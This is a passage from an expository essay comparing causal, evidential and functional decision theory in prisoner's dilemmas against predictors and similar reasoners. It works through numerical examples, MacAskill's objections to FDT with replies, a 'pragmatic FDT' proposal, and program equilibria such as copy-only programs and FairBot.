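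Someone might instead take the score as the probability that both players make the same choice. He then has to assume something about what the other player does the rest of the time. In the running example, cooperating again requires a score above 1/2 if he assumes she defects whenever she doesn't match him, and above 3/4 if he assumes she does the opposite of what he does. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

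### When it pays to cooperate with a rock

Soares complicates the case of the rock by supposing that 10% of the opponents Bill might meet are rocks marked "cooperate". The other 90% can predict Bill's whole policy, and they cooperate only with someone who would cooperate with both them and the rocks.

If Bill cooperates with everyone, he gets 2 in every game. If he defects against the rocks, he gets 3 from each of them, but the observant opponents then defect against him, and he gets at most 1 from each. His average is then at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. An FDT agent who compares policies therefore cooperates even when she can see she is facing a rock. With these payoffs, she should do so as long as rocks make up less than half the population.

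The rock still doesn't respond to her choice. She cooperates with it because of how the observant opponents respond to her policy towards rocks. Soares doubts that many such opponents exist, since few agents have any reason to punish someone for exploiting a rock. But the example shows that an FDT agent has to consider whom else she might have met, and how they would have judged her behaviour here, as well as who is in front of her.

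### Doubt about the other player's policy

Bill will seldom be sure that Rose is responding to him at all. Suppose he thinks there is a probability r that she is a *conditional cooperator*, who cooperates only if she predicts that he will cooperate with her. If she is one, she predicts him with accuracy a. If not, she ignores him and cooperates with some fixed probability k. Then

- q₁ = ra + (1 − r)k
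- q₂ = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)k

The terms with k cancel when he subtracts one from the other, which leaves a sensitivity of r(2a − 1).

An accuracy of 90% exceeds the 75% threshold in the running example, but whether Bill should cooperate also depends on r, the probability that Rose is a conditional cooperator. If r is 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is below the required 0.5, so he should defect. If r is 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.56, so he should cooperate. If Rose always defects when she is not a conditional cooperator, Bill's expected payoffs at r = 0.6 are 1.08 from cooperating and 1.12 from defecting. At r = 0.7, they are 1.26 and 1.14.

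The next table gives the probability that r has to exceed for cooperation to be worthwhile:

| Rose's accuracy | Running example | Twin dilemma payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 0.125% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 0.17% |
| 75% | Never enough | 0.2% |

In the running example, Bill has no reason to cooperate even with a perfect predictor unless he thinks it more than 50% likely that she would act on her prediction. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, he should cooperate with a 90% accurate predictor if the chance that she is a conditional cooperator is greater than one in 800.

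In the running example, what Rose does if she ignores Bill makes no difference, because k raises or lowers q₁ and q₂ equally. It does matter in Hofstadter's game. With 90% accuracy, r has to exceed about 43% for Bill to do better by cooperating if the opponents who ignore him always defect, but about 61% if they always cooperate, because defecting gains him more against a cooperator.

Bill also has to consider whether Rose can follow a conditional policy. In the discussion of *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, one commenter warns that people may adopt a theory like FDT, announce that they will cooperate with anyone else who has adopted it, and be unable to tell whether the other person really has. Such a person is closer to an unconditional cooperator than to a conditional one. If Rose would believe anyone who claimed to be cooperative, Bill should count her among the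 opponents whose choice doesn't depend on his.

### Correlation and reciprocity

A twin and a conditional cooperator give Bill different reasons to cooperate. A twin's choice matches Bill's because they reason alike, and the twin need not predict anything or care what Bill does. This reason is *correlation*, used here narrowly to mean that the two players' own decisions are alike. A conditional cooperator may reason quite differently from Bill, but she predicts what he will do and acts on that prediction. This reason is *reciprocity*. It resembles an ordinary trade, in which each side gives something up because the other would not do so otherwise, except that the players rely on predictions of each other instead of an exchange they can see.

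What a player already knows about other people can easily weaken the correlation between her choice and the other player's. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, play for the payoffs of the twin dilemma. Alice considers herself typical of people in her position and knows only that Sue is another of them. If Alice already knew exactly what fraction of such people cooperate, and that each decides independently, she would learn nothing more about Sue from her own choice. If she is unsure of the fraction, her choice is one more piece of evidence about it, and so about what Sue will do.

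Suppose Alice's prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched n such people, half of whom cooperated. In Neal's model, the sensitivity is then 1/(n + 1). With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, an EDT agent in Alice's place cooperates until n reaches about 1,000. In the running example, the agent cooperates only if n is less than 1, so knowledge equivalent to a single earlier case removes the reason to cooperate. This kind of correlation therefore gives little reason to cooperate unless the benefit is very large compared with the cost.

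Reciprocity gives Bill a reason to cooperate only if the other player predicts him accurately and has a policy of acting on that prediction. This reason does not depend on how little Bill knows about people in general.

The effects of correlation and reciprocity add together. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that Rose reasons just as Bill does and will reach the same conclusion, and a separate 0.4 probability that she is a conditional cooperator with 90% accuracy. Otherwise, she ignores him. Correlation contributes 0.2 to the sensitivity and reciprocity contributes 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Neither would be enough in the running example, but the total of 0.52 just exceeds the threshold. Bill must not count the same link twice, as he might if Rose predicts him by asking herself what she would do.

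Kindness can be added in a similar way if the payoffs measure caps or dollars rather than everything the players care about. If Bill values each unit that Rose gains at k units of his own, giving her b is worth kb to him. As a rule of thumb, he should cooperate if the sensitivity plus k exceeds c/b. Neal likewise notes that an EDT agent who cares somewhat about the other player will cooperate given an even weaker correlation.

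The rule of thumb favors cooperation in slightly too many cases, because a kind person also minds what the other player loses by cooperating. If the sensitivity is 0.32 and k is 0.2, they add up to 0.52, which is enough to pass the rule. By cooperating, Bill gains 0.64 from Rose's greater likelihood of cooperating and 0.4 from her pleasure in his cap. He loses 1 directly and another 0.064 because he minds the extra loss he can expect her to bear. That leaves him 0.024 worse off than if he had defected.

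### Translucent players

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) reach a similar condition without appealing to twins or a new theory of choice. Game theorists normally assume that players are opaque, meaning that neither can notice when the other changes his mind. Capraro and Halpern instead suppose that a change of mind may show, for example because a player who decides to defect looks guilty.

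In the model, Bill intends to cooperate and believes that Rose will cooperate with probability β. He also believes that if he switches to defecting, she will detect it and defect too with probability α. Switching therefore lowers the probability that she cooperates from β to (1 − α)β, a drop of αβ. Bill should cooperate if αβb is greater than c, which is the earlier rule with αβ as the sensitivity.

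The two probabilities multiply because being caught hurts Bill only if Rose would otherwise have cooperated. In the running example, αβ has to exceed 0.5. If he thinks Rose will cooperate with probability 0.8, a 60% chance of detection is too low to make cooperating worthwhile, but 70% is enough. If he thinks she is no more than 50% likely to cooperate, he should defect even if she is certain to detect it. Pessimism about other people can therefore undermine cooperation even between players who are easy to predict.

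Capraro and Halpern offer this as an explanation of why people cooperate in laboratory games, and it does not require the players' beliefs to be true. Subjects usually play anonymously through computers, where nobody can see a guilty look, so a player with accurate beliefs would set α to zero and defect. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others often can see such a look. In the conference version (Capraro and Halpern 2016), they cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which people overestimated how easily others could detect their lies and feelings of disgust.

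### What a causal decision theorist can accept

A causal decision theorist accepts the algebra but interprets q₁ and q₂ differently. She takes q₁ to be something like the probability that the other player *would* cooperate if she did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If her choice has no effect on his, q₁ and q₂ are equal, the sensitivity is zero, and she defects whatever the payoffs.

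She therefore rejects correlation as a reason to cooperate, however strong it is. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their model will not persuade a causal theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation. Neal, who defends CDT, supports this position by considering how cooperators fare in groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In one, 90% of people cooperate, and in the other only 10% do. Everyone plays the running example against a random member of their own group. The average payoffs are:

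| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 90% cooperate | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Group where 10% cooperate | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Both groups together | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the cooperative group, but within each group defectors do better by 1. Someone who does not know which group she is in could take her own cooperation as evidence that she is in the better one, with a sensitivity of 0.64. Neal replies that she cannot choose her group, so she should defect. For an FDT agent, the answer depends on why the groups differ. If their members cooperate for reasons unrelated to her decision procedure, she agrees with Neal. If the members of each group share a way of deciding, and she is working out what it recommends, her decision may also determine what the rest of her group does.

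A causal theorist can accept Capraro and Halpern's condition, because in their model defecting has a bad effect. Bill's change of mind shows in his face, and Rose sees it and responds. For this to happen, his decision must cause the guilty look and come early enough for her to react. If Bill blushes only because he tends to defect, he will blush whatever he now decides, and under CDT he should again defect.

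Reciprocity is a harder case. If Rose has already predicted Bill's choice from his past behaviour, that choice cannot affect her prediction, so a causal theorist treats the prediction as fixed, like the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts in full. If an accurate enough simulation of a mind is itself conscious, Bill can't tell whether he is the real Bill or the simulated one. If he is the simulated one, his choice affects what Rose does.

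Neal uses this argument to show that CDT recommends taking one box from such a predictor, and the argument also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Rose runs one simulation of Bill and cooperates only if the simulated Bill does. Bill thinks he is equally likely to be the real Bill or the simulated one, and in both cases he wants the real Bill to do well. If he cooperates, there is a 50% chance that he causes Rose to give the real Bill b, and a 50% chance that he reduces the real Bill's payoff by c. Since b is greater than c in every game of this form, CDT recommends cooperating. But Neal thinks that simulations this good are far beyond present technology, and that players who are merely alike should defect.

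## Which predictions count as depending on one's decision

FDT can recommend different choices against two equally accurate predictors. Suppose Bill plays the running example against Rose, who cooperates if she expects him to cooperate. She correctly predicts 90% of cooperators and 90% of defectors. She might do this by simulating each opponent in detail. Or she might ask only whether he is Scottish or English, in a world where 90% of Scots cooperate, 90% of the English defect, and she meets equal numbers of both.

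If Rose uses the simulation, Bill's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when his procedure outputs "cooperate" and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 when it outputs "defect", so an FDT agent cooperates. If Rose goes by nationality, her prediction is the same whatever Bill decides. If he is Scottish, she cooperates, and he gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he is English, she defects, and he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. An FDT agent therefore defects in both cases.

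Rose's predictions are equally accurate in both versions, so Bill can't decide from her accuracy alone. He also has to know why she is usually right, and critics of FDT doubt that this question always has a definite answer.

### From an exact copy to a guess

Many methods of prediction lie between these two. At one extreme, an exact copy of Bill takes Rose's place, and a fault reverses the copy's choice one time in ten. Next comes the simulation. Rose might instead be a friend who imagines how Bill would weigh the considerations. She might look up what he did in earlier games of this kind, or she might go by his nationality. If every method is 90% accurate for both choices, the three theories recommend the following:

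| Basis of the prediction | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Simulation | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Rough model of Bill's reasoning | Defect | Cooperate, unless he knows his own motives too well | Cooperate, if the model follows his reasoning closely enough |
| Past behaviour | Defect | Defect, if he knows his own record | Depends on whether he decided in the same way then |
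| Nationality | Defect | Defect, if he knows his nationality | Defect |

A CDT agent defects in every case because his choice has no effect on Rose's. The one exception, which Neal argues for, is a simulation so detailed that Bill might be the simulated one.

An EDT agent who knew only how accurate Rose was would cooperate in every row, since 1.8 is more than 1.2. But people usually know their own nationality. A Scottish EDT agent who knows how Rose predicts is already certain that she will cooperate, so his choice gives him no further evidence about hers, and he defects.

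The rough model is the hardest case for an FDT agent. A friend may predict Bill's choice by going through some of his own steps, such as comparing the value of a second cap with his dislike of being exploited. If those steps had led Bill to a different conclusion, her prediction would have been different too. Another friend might notice only that Bill smiles a lot and that people who smile tend to cooperate. She may be just as accurate, but her method doesn't involve Bill's deliberation.

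### What a causal graph can settle

A more detailed kind of graph makes these verdicts easier to check. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give each variable a second node for the rule that governs it. Bill's choice has one node, and his *decision rule*, which determines how he chooses, has another. Rose's prediction likewise has one node for what she predicts and another for how she arrives at it.

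When Rose simulates Bill, an arrow runs from his decision rule to her way of predicting him. No arrow runs from his choice to her prediction. A CDT agent's intervention on the choice therefore leaves the prediction as it was, while for an EDT agent the choice is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues define an FDT agent as one who intervenes on the rule itself. She picks the rule d̃ with the highest value of

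E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

where U is her payoff and D̃ is her decision rule. She does not condition on anything she has observed.

The same method applies to the other rows of the table. If Rose goes by nationality, the arrows run from Bill's nationality to his decision rule and to her prediction. Setting the rule changes neither his nationality nor her prediction. If she goes by past behaviour, the arrows run from the rule Bill used in earlier games to his record, and from his record to her prediction. He can treat her prediction as depending on his present rule only if he used the same rule in those games. If he took up FDT last week, he played them by a different rule.

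These graphs also show that part of the case for cooperation needs no new idea of dependence. MacDermott and colleagues describe an "updateless" version of CDT, in which the agent uses ordinary causation but compares decision rules instead of acts and sets her observations aside. Four of the theories they compare give these results:

| Theory | How the agent compares options | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
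|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Intervenes on her act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on her rule, using physical causation | One box | Defect |
| EDT | Conditions on her act | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | Intervenes on her rule, using logical dependence | One box | Cooperate |

A predictor who has examined the agent's decision rule is causally affected by it, so an updateless CDT agent takes one box. The twin hasn't examined her rule. His rule and hers come from the same source code, but physically changing the rule in her head would not change his. To cooperate, she has to suppose that the code itself worked differently wherever it runs. Reciprocity from a good predictor can therefore rest on physical causation alone, but cooperation based on the correlation between similar reasoners requires FDT's distinctive notion of dependence.

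A causal decision theorist can accept these graphs and still ask why Bill should evaluate rules, since he is choosing an act and can't now choose which rule he had when Rose examined him.

Both theories also need a way to work out their graphs. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could in principle assign decision rules to people at random before Rose makes her predictions, then check whether her predictions vary with the rules. Nobody knows of an equivalent experiment for logical dependence, a gap that MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's "epistemic problem".

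### Most predictors don't run the agent's algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raised three objections to the line between predictions that count and those that don't. His objection from ordinary predictors runs as follows:

1. On its most natural reading, FDT counts a prediction as depending on the agent's decision only if the predictor runs her algorithm, runs one sufficiently like it, or has a representation of it.
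2. Most ways of predicting people involve none of these.
3. An FDT agent will therefore take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem.
4. The intuition that one should take one box has nothing to do with how the predictor works.
5. FDT therefore gives the wrong answer in most instances of the very problem that motivated it.

In support of step 2, MacAskill imagines three predictors. The first knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and the second knows how she has acted before. The third has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. These predictors do not have to be good, because Lewis showed that a predictor slightly better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem.

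Most defenders of FDT deny step 4. One commenter on MacAskill's essay considers a predictor who puts the million in the box for every Scot and for no English person. An English agent who takes one box gives up $1,000 with no chance of getting the million. Another suggests asking whether the predictor relies on features that the agent controls by deciding or on features she can't control. Abram Demski, who defends a theory closely related to FDT, draws the same distinction between *evidential* Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction, and *functional* ones, in which the prediction depends on her decision procedure. On this view, it doesn't count against FDT if its agents take both boxes in problems that are only evidential.

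This reply succeeds, but it weakens the popular argument that one-boxers end up rich. One-boxers also end up rich when the predictor relies on nationality, because most of them are then Scottish. FDT's proponents must instead claim that an agent *would have been* richer if her decision procedure had produced a different output, which a causal theorist will dispute.

The correlation may also break down once people reason this way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a population of only EDT agents, nobody would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. Similarly, if every Scot defected after working out that Rose goes by nationality, she would be wrong about all of them. She achieves her 90% success rate with people who mostly haven't thought about how she predicts.

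Demski also questions step 2, because nationality could be correlated with cooperation through how Scots reason. Suppose that a tenth of Scots, including Bill, grew up with a fairy tale that still shapes how they decide. If Bill imagines deciding differently, perhaps he should imagine the other readers of the tale deciding differently too. Rose's prediction would then depend on his decision, but perhaps too weakly to change. If 90% of Scots cooperate and every reader of the tale switched to defecting, 80% would still cooperate, and Rose would still expect Scots to cooperate.

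MacAskill anticipates the answer that crude predictions might depend on the agent's decision in some looser sense. He says that without an account of that dependence, nobody can check the claim, and FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replies that CDT also takes its causal structure as given. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might learn that it "controls" the copy more easily than that the two run on separate computers. Still, he agrees that the difficulty is serious. He says it would be damning if a rival theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can.

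### A tiny change in the predictor

MacAskill next argues that FDT's recommendations can change because of differences too small to justify the change. In his first case, a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box through a blind mechanism. This is a mere statistical regularity, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. In the second case, a person checks for the condition and puts the money in when she finds it. She is making a prediction, so an FDT agent presumably takes one box. The condition leads to the same result in both cases, and the only difference is that its influence passes through a person in the second.

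Many cases lie in between. The person might understand little or nothing of what she is doing. Or the condition itself might gradually become more complicated until it resembles a predictor. MacAskill argues that at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds this very implausible.

One commenter on the essay denies that the recommendation changes when the person steps in. The person responds only to the condition, which influences the agent's decision but does not depend on it. An FDT agent should therefore take both boxes from her too, just as he should defect against Rose when she relies on nationality. Whether someone is making a prediction does not determine what the agent should do.

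Demski replies more generally that any theory that recommends the option with the highest expected value will switch suddenly when another option overtakes it. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two hotels will likewise switch when a penny's increase makes it the more expensive one. CDT's recommendation can also switch suddenly when causal structure changes. Suppose that a biased coin determines whether Rose sees Bill's choice before she makes her own. If she sees it, she matches it 90% of the time. Otherwise, she relies on a forecast that is also 90% accurate. If Bill follows EDT, he treats both cases alike, but if he follows CDT, he counts only the chance that Rose sees his choice, so he cooperates if that chance is above 62.5% and defects if it is below.

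Suppose an FDT agent is unsure whether Rose's prediction depends on his procedure, and let d be the probability that it does. His expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 1.6d − 1, so he switches at the same figure, 0.625. The gain is −0.008 when d is 0.62 and +0.008 when d is 0.63, so he has almost nothing at stake near the point where his choice changes.

That answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees or the agent is unsure where it begins. But if dependence is all or nothing and the agent knows exactly where it begins, the value of cooperating compared with defecting still jumps from −1 to +0.6 at that point. A CDT agent can face a jump of the same size when someone plugs in a cable, but the cable obviously changes what happens. In MacAskill's sequence of cases, nothing observable need change at the step where dependence begins. FDT's defenders therefore have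 good reason to say that dependence comes in degrees, although they have not yet said how to measure it.

### The calculator with reversed signs

The third objection applies even to a predictor who runs a full simulation. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where we expect none, and none where we expect one. Given 2 + 3, the foreign calculator displays −5. MacAskill asks whether the two calculators run the same algorithm.

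If the minus sign means what it usually means, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the algorithms differ. But if people in that country write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill argues that no deeper fact settles the matter, because which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how someone chooses to read its inputs and outputs. The same is true of an agent and her simulation, so she should take one box if they are read as running the same algorithm and both boxes if they aren't.

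A looser standard creates a different problem because it counts too many processes as running the agent's algorithm. Many accounts of computation say that a physical process runs an algorithm if its states can be matched to the algorithm's steps, and with enough ingenuity almost any process can be matched to almost any algorithm. MacAskill supposes that part of the US economy happens to match the FDT agent's algorithm. When the agent imagines her algorithm giving a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy as well.

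The reversed signs need not be a problem for an FDT agent, because anyone who sees one display can work out the other, whatever the minus sign means. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about an agent who outputs "two-box" while her simulation outputs "deux boîtes". The agent can ask what follows if the two outputs change together, without deciding whether they are really the same. The simulation may also run faster or use more power, but these differences matter only if something in the problem depends on them.

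The economy is a harder case, and Demski accepts that a successful account must exclude matches of that kind. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering or consciousness consists in running certain computations already needs there to be facts about which computations a brain runs. He also suggests that, because an agent's probabilities are partly subjective, perhaps her view of what depends on her decision can be too. He admits that less indeterminacy would still be better.

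Demski also points to simplified models in which the dependence is exact. In one, *modal UDT*, the agent is a program that uses provability logic to reason about what it can prove. It will take only one action, but what it can and can't prove gives it a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. Another model treats a decision problem as a branching game for one player. The designer marks the points at which the same policy operates, including any point inside a predictor's simulation, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value at the start of the game.

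These models show that FDT's central idea is coherent. They don't resolve MacAskill's objection, because the person who builds the model decides in advance which parts of it the agent's policy controls. Someone has to make that same judgement about two calculators or two people before modelling them.

### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, *pragmatic FDT*, turns this judgement into part of the agent's task. Its proposer doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same, and avoids reasoning about impossible suppositions. The agent looks for a usable match between her own decision process and something else in the world, in four steps:

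1. **Baseline.** She works out which act CDT recommends and its expected value.
2. **Search.** She looks for processes that probably match her own. Two processes match if she can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other and always get the corresponding answer.
3. **Evaluate.** For each possible match, she finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, she assumes that the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
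4. **Adopt or default.** If the best of these policies beats the baseline, she follows it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

Suppose Bill's baseline is the payoff of 1 he gets when he and Rose both defect. He thinks there is a 60% chance that her model of him matches his decision process perfectly. If he cooperates, he gets 2 if the model matches and 0 if it doesn't. His expected payoff from cooperating is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is above the baseline, so he cooperates. If the chance were 40%, the expected payoff would be 0.8, and he would defect.

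The match can be partial, as long as the two players can be sure that they will both cooperate or both defect. To look for a match, the agent uses people's ordinary methods for judging whether two processes do the same job. Exact copies are easiest to recognise, followed by the same program on different machines, and then different programs for the same task, such as two chess engines that always choose the same move. If she can't see inside a process, she can test it on a wide range of inputs and try hard to find one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can ask for randomised trials to check whether the predictions track people's decisions or some superficial trait.

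This handles the calculators, which match once the signs are translated, and the economy, where nobody has found a match that an agent could use. If a predictor relies on a gene that is 99.9% correlated with taking both boxes, the agent cannot establish that the gene would vary with her decision, so she takes both boxes.

The proposer says that the recommendation may switch discontinuously more than once, depending on how the predictor works. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually if the predictor is a shrewd human judge, whose gut feeling follows the agent's reasoning only loosely. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both boxes in reality.

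The proposal has drawbacks. Accepting it means conceding most of MacAskill's first objection, since an agent who finds no reliable match behaves exactly like a CDT agent, and with human predictors she will often find none. It also makes the right choice depend on how good she is at searching. Two agents with the same goals in the same situation may rightly choose differently because only one of them has noticed that she is facing a near-copy. Finally, the four steps include a way to use the probability of a match but no way to estimate it in a given case.

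The baseline also causes a problem if Bill begins 90% confident that Rose will cooperate. CDT then values defecting at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Mutual cooperation gives him only 2, so no match could beat the baseline. Yet he might be confident in Rose because he expects to cooperate and thinks she will see that. The procedure therefore seems to need another rule, such as requiring the baseline to use the response a CDT agent could expect from her. The proposer also acknowledges that a predictor who understood the procedure could defeat it, for example by rewarding agents for choosing their second-best option.

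### Evidence and self-knowledge

An evidential decision theorist does not need these distinctions, because she needs only the probability of each outcome given her act and what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that she could estimate these probabilities by watching similar people face the same choice and recording what they saw, did and received. Whether the predictor ran a simulation, read a record or asked about nationality matters only through its effect on these probabilities.

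This is a disadvantage when she learns about herself. One fact *screens off* a second from a third if, once she knows the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability she gives the third. In symbols, T screens off the act A from the state S if P(S | A, T) = P(S | T). If Rose bases her prediction on Bill's nationality, his nationality screens off his choice from her prediction. Before he takes his nationality into account, the probability that she cooperates is 0.9 if he cooperates and 0.1 if he defects. Once he takes it into account, the probability is the same for both choices, so the sensitivity is zero.

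The tickle defence, which allowed an EDT agent to smoke, applies the same idea to motives. Huttegger (2023) sets out Eells's general version in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. A common cause of the choice and the prediction can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so an EDT agent takes both boxes. A sufficiently self-aware EDT agent would defect against Rose for the same reason.

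Whether deliberation leads to this point is disputed. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who gradually becomes more inclined towards whichever option currently looks better. He assumed that the correlation between choice and prediction fades as she becomes certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, taking one box looks better, so she moves towards it. As she grows more certain, the correlation fades and the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes starts to attract her. She ends up almost, but never completely, certain that she will take one box.

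Huttegger argues, against Skyrms, that the correlation should fade as deliberation goes on, because an agent learns about her motives by deliberating, whether or not she is close to a decision. With that change, she ends up taking both boxes from almost any starting point. In the running example, Bill would switch to defecting once self-knowledge had reduced the sensitivity from 0.8 to below 0.5. Huttegger claims only a partial reconciliation with CDT, since the two theories can still disagree when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

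Self-knowledge does less to weaken the correlation with an exact copy. Bill may know all of his beliefs and desires without knowing what they will lead him to do, just as someone can know that two calculators are adding 6288 and 1048 without knowing the answer. In the version of the twin dilemma that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can find out what her source code recommends only by deciding. Her choice gives her new information about her twin, so EDT recommends cooperation.

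EDT is therefore closer to FDT than the two slogans suggest. Both can favour cooperating with copies and defecting against Rose when she bases her prediction on nationality, although EDT reaches the second verdict only if Bill knows how he is classified. They still differ on the letter about termites, where self-knowledge doesn't stop an EDT agent from paying. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT encourages agents to manage the news, but they argue that Newcomb's problem can't show this because FDT gives the same verdict there.

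MacDermott and colleagues suggest a compromise in the form of an *updateless* EDT agent, who conditions on her decision rule but not on her observations. She needs only observational data, and they think she is probably an adequate substitute for an FDT agent, since the two seem to differ only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion. Rose's question about nationality looks like such a case. If Bill doesn't condition on being Scottish, a cooperative decision rule again becomes evidence that he is Scottish, so he cooperates with someone whose prediction he can't influence.

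### Two strangers

Now suppose Bill and Rose have never met, and neither has any special means of predicting the other. They have read some of the same books, both find FDT persuasive, and agree about much else. How much should these similarities count in favour of cooperation?

The amount of reasoning Rose and Bill share is a poor guide to whether her choice varies with his. They might agree on nine considerations out of ten, but if Rose's choice depends only on the tenth, it doesn't vary with Bill's at all. Or they might agree on almost nothing except one argument, and their choices will still match if that argument decides the question for both of them. An FDT agent in Bill's position has to estimate the probability that the step that decides his choice also decides hers.

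If Bill puts this probability at 0.3 and thinks that Rose's choice is otherwise unrelated to his, the sensitivity is 0.3. That is too low to justify cooperating in the running example, where it would leave him worse off by 0.4 on average. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, cooperating would leave him better off by $299,000 on average. Even the link through a fairy tale would justify cooperating with those payoffs. A one in ten chance that the tale shaped both their decisions in the same way would make cooperating worth an extra $99,000.

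If Bill followed CDT instead, he would defect at any level of similarity. Under EDT, he might start with a figure higher than 0.3, because he could also count a shared temperament or upbringing, but he would have to discount whatever he already knew about his own. Under pragmatic FDT, he would need positive evidence of a match. He could compare answers with a colleague on a range of difficult problems, especially those on which people tend to disagree. He would have no such evidence about a stranger, so with the payoffs of the running example he would usually defect.

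Even two followers of FDT may estimate their similarity differently. If Bill thinks there is a 60% chance that their reasoning matches and Rose thinks the chance is 40%, then under FDT he should cooperate and she should defect, which gives her 3 and him nothing.

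## When each party predicts the other

So far, Rose has mostly been the one predicting Bill. Now suppose both are conditional cooperators. To predict Rose, Bill has to work out what she will predict about him. That depends on his own choice, which he can't make until he has predicted hers. Rose has the same problem.

Under these policies, both parties could cooperate or both could defect, and in either case each would have predicted the other correctly. The policies don't determine which will happen. Other pairs of policies have no consistent outcome. If Bill copies whatever he predicts Rose will do, while Rose does the opposite of what she predicts Bill will do, at least one of them must predict wrongly.

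Theorists study this circle with computer programs, because one program can read another's code in full. In a *program game*, Bill and Rose each submit a program. Each program reads the other's code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Such games could also arise in practice. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the program it uses to decide its donations. He adds that laws and constitutions make governments partly readable in a similar way.

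### Cooperating only with a copy

R. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 each described the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects.

If Bill and Rose both submit this copy-only program in the running example, the codes match and each player gets 2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Rose, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Each program only compares two pieces of text and doesn't have to predict what the other will do, so the circle of mutual prediction never starts.

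That is also the program's weakness. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a changed comment is enough to prevent cooperation. If Bill adds a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer ignores, his program still follows the same rule, but the codes no longer match, so both programs defect. Adding a space has the same effect, as does rewriting the rule as "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but strangers who write their programs separately are very unlikely to produce the same one.

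Bill could give his program a list of other programs to accept, but he would have to decide in advance which ones belong on it. He could also use a looser test of the text, but that is easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Tennenholtz also showed that, besides mutual cooperation, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as she could get if the other tried to minimize her payoff. In the running example, that minimum is 1. Rose could therefore submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Bill submits a particular program that always cooperates, and that otherwise always defects. If Bill submits that program, he gets 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, while Rose gets 0.6 × 2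 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.4. He has no reason to switch, because he would get at most 1 with any other program.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible for Bill and Rose but doesn't guarantee it.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A less brittle program would respond to what its opponent does rather than to how its opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes one called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be represented as numbers, so Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what a program will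 do.

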